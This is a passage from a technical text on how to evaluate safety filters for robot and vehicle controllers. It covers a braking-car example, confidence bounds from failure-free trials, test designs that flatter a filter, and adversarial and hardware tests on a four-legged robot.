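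Comparisons of computing time can also unfairly favour one design if they report only milliseconds per decision, which leaves out the computation done beforehand. Schoellig and colleagues separate the computation needed to construct a safety certificate from the computation needed to use it. A Hamilton–Jacobi filter takes a lot of computation to prepare but little to run, while a predictive filter needs little preparation but solves an optimization problem at every step.

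The braking car example shows how the measures can conflict. The policy again always proposes coasting, and the car starts 80 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. One filter enforces the exact rule, d ≥ v²/10, and the other enforces the four-second gap, d ≥ 4v. Both prevent the car from hitting the wall, but for speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 metres, the second filter accepts only 69% of the maximal safe set.

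With the exact rule, the car is within a metre of the wall after 5.4 seconds. With the four-second gap, it starts to slow immediately but brakes more and more gently, so it takes 17.5 seconds to get that close. The squared corrections, added up over time, total 100 for the exact rule and 50 for the four-second gap, so a comparison based only on violations and corrections would rank the slower filter higher.

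*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. It tested three filters on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. The filters used a simple barrier from earlier work, a barrier derived from full braking, and a learned function. Each filter was safe in all 20 of its runs. But integrating the published formulas shows that, if the controller can react instantly, the simple barrier's set covers only about 3.5% of the maximal safe set and the braking barrier's about 25%. The learned function recovered nearly all of the maximal safe set.

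### What a test can establish, and what a proof can

If a machine fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049, so a machine with a failure rate of 1% or higher would complete 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. If a machine does complete them, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at this confidence level is about 3/n. Fifty safe trials give a bound of 5.8%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million safe trials. One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

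Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the length of a trial. If each trial lasts 30 seconds, 1% means 1.2 failures per hour of operation. The trials must also be independent and come from the same conditions as later use, so 300 consecutive seconds of one flight don't count as 300 trials. Running one trained network 300 times tests only that network, not how often the training method produces a bad one. Krasowski and colleagues did ten training runs per configuration, which gives some evidence about the method, but ten is a small sample.

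The proof that the braking car can always stop from d ≥ v²/10 covers every speed and distance, including combinations that no tester would think to try. But it does not apply on a wet road, where the car cannot brake at the assumed 5 m/s². It also covers only the constraint as the designer wrote it. If d is measured from a sensor a metre behind the front bumper, the car can hit the wall without violating d ≥ 0.

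In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. Krasowski and colleagues add that the sensors need checking too, because a filter that receives the wrong state can approve a fatal action. They recommend conformance checking, which tests whether a model, including its allowance for disturbances, covers the behaviour recorded on the real machine. If it does, the model can be much simpler than the machine. However, the check applies only to the behaviour that was recorded.

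A barrier can pass every test run without being valid, as Oh and colleagues' pendulum example shows. The simple barrier comes from a paper that did not limit the motor's strength, and it is invalid once the limit applies. It still passed all 20 runs, each of which started near the edge of its set and included a disturbance computed to defeat it. These runs were harder than random ones but left most starting points untested.

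### How a test can flatter a filter

Tests can miss a filter's conservatism if they start only from states inside that filter's safe set. Yun and colleagues had good reason to start there, since a filter's guarantee applies only inside its own set, but this means a filter with a tiny safe set is tested only from easy states. In the pendulum test, each filter started near the edge of its own set, so the simple barrier was never tested on the fast swings that the learned function allowed. A fairer comparison would start every method from the same states and report how many of those states each filter rejects.

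Tests often use the filter's own model as the simulator, as Zhao and colleagues did in Safety Gym. Similarly, Krasowski and colleagues drew disturbances from the same bounded set that their proof assumes. When the disturbances match the proof's assumptions, the theorem already predicts zero violations, so the test mainly checks for programming errors.

Comparisons between filters and cost budgets are also uneven because cost budgets allow some violations. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a chosen probability, and constraints that the controller is only encouraged to satisfy. They classify budgets on expected cost at the last and lowest level. A policy that uses up its budget of 25 meets its specification but looks like a failure in a table of violations.

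*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) compares methods from different levels. Its predictive filter models the machine with several neural networks and accepts an action only if all of them predict that the plan is safe. The filter had significantly fewer violations than constrained reinforcement learning methods, and none when it also received a rough model of the machine's dynamics. But its safety argument assumes that every run starts inside a known safe set, that a safe controller has already collected data, and that the networks are accurate enough. The result therefore shows the combined value of the filter and this additional knowledge. A tester could separate their effects by giving the competing methods the same data and setting their budgets to zero.

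Results can also omit infeasible steps, in which the optimizer finds no valid plan. When this happens in Gronauer and colleagues' method, the filter continues with the last valid plan. Krasowski and colleagues likewise fall back on an earlier solution or a failsafe controller. Both responses are sensible, but the machine is then following a plan made for an earlier state, and errors in the model accumulate. If neither run violates a constraint, a run with 100 such steps gets the same violation count as a run with none. Krasowski and colleagues' results tables list rewards, interventions and violations, but not infeasible steps. Reporting the number of infeasible steps and the longest unbroken series of them would show how much of the safety came from the fallback.

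### Testing outside the filter's assumptions

To find out whether a guarantee holds on a real machine, a tester has to break the assumptions behind it. An adversary that searches for the most harmful sequence of disturbances does this better than random noise, which may almost never produce that sequence by chance.

Oh and colleagues tested a new safety filter on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with 36 state variables. A trained opponent could push the robot's body anywhere and in any direction with up to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object. A run counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 runs. A filter that switched to a backup policy at the last moment raised this to 38%, but often kept the robot from making progress. The new filter, which corrects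 actions gradually, kept the robot safe in all 50 runs and made much smaller corrections.

The gap between 38% and 100% is far too large to be due to chance. Still, 50 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, even against this opponent. The test also favours the new filter, because the filter uses the opponent's network to predict the worst push when it checks an action, so it faced exactly the attacks it predicted. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against similar opponents. Another opponent, trained separately against the finished filter, would be a more independent test.

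Tests can also measure how much disturbance a machine withstands. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) build a filter around the smallest total disturbance that would cause a failure while a fallback policy is in control. For the braking car, this measure differs from the distance left after a full stop. A car 42 metres from the wall at 20 m/s would stop 2 metres short of it, and so would a car 12 metres away at 10 m/s. But a sudden push that adds about 0.5 m/s to the first car's speed would make it crash, while the second car could withstand a push nearly twice as large.

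So and colleagues tested the filter under conditions absent from its training. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five other robots that normally moved at 0.9 m/s, while an adversary briefly pushed the other robots towards it. They ran each method 200 times at each of 40 settings, from permissive to cautious. They plotted the share of runs without a collision against the share in which the robot reached the finish line, so that a filter could not come out best simply by keeping the robot still. With a Hamilton–Jacobi filter, the robot collided too often when the filter was designed for small disturbances and made too little progress when it was designed for large ones. The new filter achieved a better combination of safety and progress than any of the other methods.

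In another task, six robots swapped places while their motors responded with a delay that none of the filters had been trained on. The Hamilton–Jacobi filter performed about as well as the other method at moderate delays but much worse at longer ones. Testing only one moderate delay would not have shown this difference.

The more settings a tester tries, the more likely it is that one will appear safer than it is. For a task with noisy steering, So and colleagues report the fastest time to the goal among the settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs. A setting with a true safety rate of 93% has roughly a one in six chance of meeting that threshold in 200 runs, so if 40 settings are tried, some may meet it by luck. A tester can avoid this by using one group of runs to choose the setting and another to measure its safety.

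They also tried the filter on a real Go2, which had to visit four waypoints in 30 seconds while a small drone made random turns towards it. In training, the simulated drone always flew straight at a constant speed. The new filter had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to the last waypoint. This is valuable evidence because So and colleagues' proof covers only the exact value of the smallest harmful disturbance, and the robot used a learned approximation of it.

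Hardware trials include friction, delays and motor behaviour that a simulator may leave out, but they can also simplify. In this trial, a positioning system supplied the locations of both robots, and a central computer sent their commands. The trial therefore tested the filter against real motion and an unpredictable drone, but not against the errors a robot makes when it has to locate the drone with its own cameras.
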